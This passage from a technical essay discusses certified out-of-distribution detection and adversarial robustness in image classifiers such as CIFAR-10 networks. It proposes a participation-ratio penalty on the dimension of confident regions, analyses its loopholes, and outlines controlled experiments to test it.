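Later methods prove that confidence stays low instead of relying on a search. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit when each pixel may change by at most ε. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers bounds the difference between any two class scores, and training makes that bound small around unfamiliar images. In one example with ε = 0.01, a CIFAR-10 network provably gives no class more than 22.7% confidence for any allowed change to a photograph of a chimpanzee.

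This guarantee is hard to enforce for every unfamiliar image. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their web photographs, but the rest still included animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10's classes. Requiring low confidence around all of these photographs also lowered confidence on real test images, so on CIFAR-10 they enforce the guarantee only for the easier share of each batch. Removing unrecognisable inputs from a confident region requires a collection that contains no recognisable ones. Noise is one such collection, but the network seems to learn less about photographs from it.

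Work on certified detection has mostly not addressed attacks on real images. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) guarantees low confidence far from the training data, with uniform noise as one possible source of unfamiliar images. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) explicitly excludes attacks on images from the training distribution, to avoid harming performance on those images.

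Energy-based models use the classifier's scores to judge how probable an image is as well as which class it belongs to, and give probable images low "energy". *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) reports that this improves robustness and the detection of unfamiliar images. Augustin and colleagues re-tested its CIFAR-10 network and found robust accuracy of 40.5% at an L₂ limit of 0.5, well below that of adversarial training, and separation under attack of only 14.6%.

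*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines energy-based and adversarial training. The method searches for adversarial examples with high energy and trains the network to give them energies closer to those of clean images. This brings attacked photographs into the region where the model assigns high probability, as a person would want, but the method does not measure or penalise the region's dimension.

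### How a dimension penalty could work

Nobody appears to have tested the following designs. The simplest penalty would apply Salvatore and colleagues' sampling method at every weight update.

1. For each class, run the search from 128 noise images until the confidence reaches the threshold p₀.
2. Compute the participation ratio d of the 128 end points.
3. Add β · log d to the training loss, where β sets the strength of the penalty.
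4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and update them.

Step 4 is difficult because the end points depend on the weights through the whole search. One could differentiate every step of the search, which takes a lot of memory. A cheaper approximation uses the fact that each end point x lies on the boundary where p(c | x) = p₀. If a change in the weights alters the confidence at x by Δp, and g is the gradient of p(c | x) with respect to x, then the nearby boundary moves by about

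−Δp · g / ‖g‖²

To first order, the penalty therefore raises or lowers the network's confidence at each end point, whichever reduces d. Unlike ACET, it may raise confidence at some noise images. This approximation ignores changes in the search route and the limits on pixel values.

With ten classes, 128 samples per class and 100 steps per search, the penalty would require 128,000 gradient computations per update. That is about 125 times the 1,024 required for adversarial training with seven-step PGD and a batch of 128. Penalising one class per update or reusing old end points would reduce the computation.

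### A small batch hides most of the dimension

The participation ratio of N samples cannot exceed N − 1, so the measured ratio for a batch of 128 is at most 127. The earlier formula for noise images, D / (1 + D/N), also holds roughly for other Gaussian samples if the true ratio replaces D. By that formula, a region with a true ratio of 3,072 would have a measured ratio of about 123 in a batch of 128, and one with a true ratio of 1,500 would have about 118. Halving the true ratio lowers the penalised number by only 4%, so the penalty would provide little incentive in training to reduce the true dimension.

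A different estimator can remove the ceiling of 127, which appears because the usual formula includes the product of each sample with itself. We can split the 128 samples into 64 pairs and take the difference within each pair, divided by √2. These differences have mean zero and the same covariance as the samples. The average squared inner product between two separate differences then estimates Σλⱼ², and their average squared length estimates Σλⱼ. For uniform noise, the resulting ratio would have a typical error of about 3%.

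### Stretching one direction satisfies the penalty

As the earlier example of lighter and darker noise images showed, one strong direction can greatly lower the participation ratio. Take 3,072 eigenvalues equal to 1 and raise one of them to 100. The ratio becomes

(3,071 + 100)² / (3,071 + 100²) = 3,171² / 13,071 ≈ 769

The ratio drops by three-quarters, although the region has not become narrower in any direction.

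Gradient descent would tend towards this kind of solution. If a is a sample's coordinate along principal direction j, measured from the mean, the derivative of d with respect to a is proportional to

a · (1 − λⱼ · Σλ / Σλ²)

To lower d, the penalty therefore shrinks directions whose variance is below Σλ²/Σλ and stretches those above it. With eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, this threshold is 3, so the penalty stretches the direction that is already widest. The derivative is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the penalty would also start slowly on an ordinary network, whose samples are close to uniform noise and so have nearly equal eigenvalues.

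A network could produce the ratio of 769 using brightness alone. If it gave low confidence to images of medium brightness, the search would have to make about half of the noise images lighter and the other half darker. A standard deviation in brightness of 0.052, or about 13 of the 255 grey levels, is enough to produce the ratio. Many photographs are already that light or dark, so lowering confidence at medium brightness would do little to protect them.

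A count that falls only when variance shrinks would remove this loophole. One candidate is Σ λⱼ/(λⱼ + z), the formula Khachaturov and Mullins applied to the curvature of the loss. With z = 1, raising one eigenvalue from 1 to 100 changes the total from 1,536 to about 1,536.5, so stretching no longer lowers the count. But this formula needs the individual eigenvalues, which the pairwise estimator does not provide. Small batches therefore become a problem again, because a batch of 128 has at most 127 nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping several thousand recent end points per class in memory might be a workable compromise.

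### An experiment that changes only the dimension

A causal test must change the dimension of the confident region while holding other likely causes of robustness fixed. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* used bottlenecks to do this for representation dimension. For confident regions, one could start from a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and continue training copies of it in four groups.

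| Group | Addition to adversarial training | What the group controls for or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Extra training with the same total computation | Longer training |
| Penalty | Confidence changes that lower the dimension | Whether lower dimension improves robustness |
| Shuffled | The same confidence changes, assigned to end points at random | Lower or higher confidence on noise in general |
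| Reversed | Confidence changes that raise the dimension | Whether robustness survives a higher dimension |

The reversed group tests Salvatore and colleagues' claim that robustness requires a low-dimensional region. If the region's dimension rose from 250 to 2,500 in this group and robust accuracy stayed the same, the claim would be wrong, at least for dimension as they measure it.

Researchers could match clean accuracy by training each group at several penalty strengths and comparing networks whose clean accuracies are within half a point of each other. They could match confidence by rescaling each network's class scores before measuring the dimension, so that all networks have the same median confidence on correctly classified photographs. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, six runs per group would usually be enough to detect a difference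 of one point.

The final measurement of dimension should use a different quantity from the one that training penalised. Fort and colleagues' flat random sections start from photographs, so they would show whether the region had shrunk there too. Experiments should also measure the size of the input gradients at test photographs, because smaller gradients alone could explain a gain in robustness.

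Robust accuracy should count only correct answers, with no option to reject an input. The evaluation should include AutoAttack, the earlier checks for masking, and attacks that use many restarts and optimize differences between class scores, which remain informative when the probabilities are nearly equal. CCAT shows how many adversarial examples a single attack can miss on a network trained to be unsure.

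Two experiments that need less compute could come first. Stutz and colleagues published their trained networks, so anyone could measure the participation ratio of CCAT's confident regions and compare it with that of adversarially trained networks. The second experiment would continue adversarially training a robust network while also training it to classify noise images confidently by an arbitrary rule, such as which half of the image is brighter. Noise images lie far from photographs, so the network may be able to learn both tasks. If it does, its confident regions would probably have a participation ratio near 3,000 by the usual sampling method, and AutoAttack could measure how much robust accuracy the network had lost.
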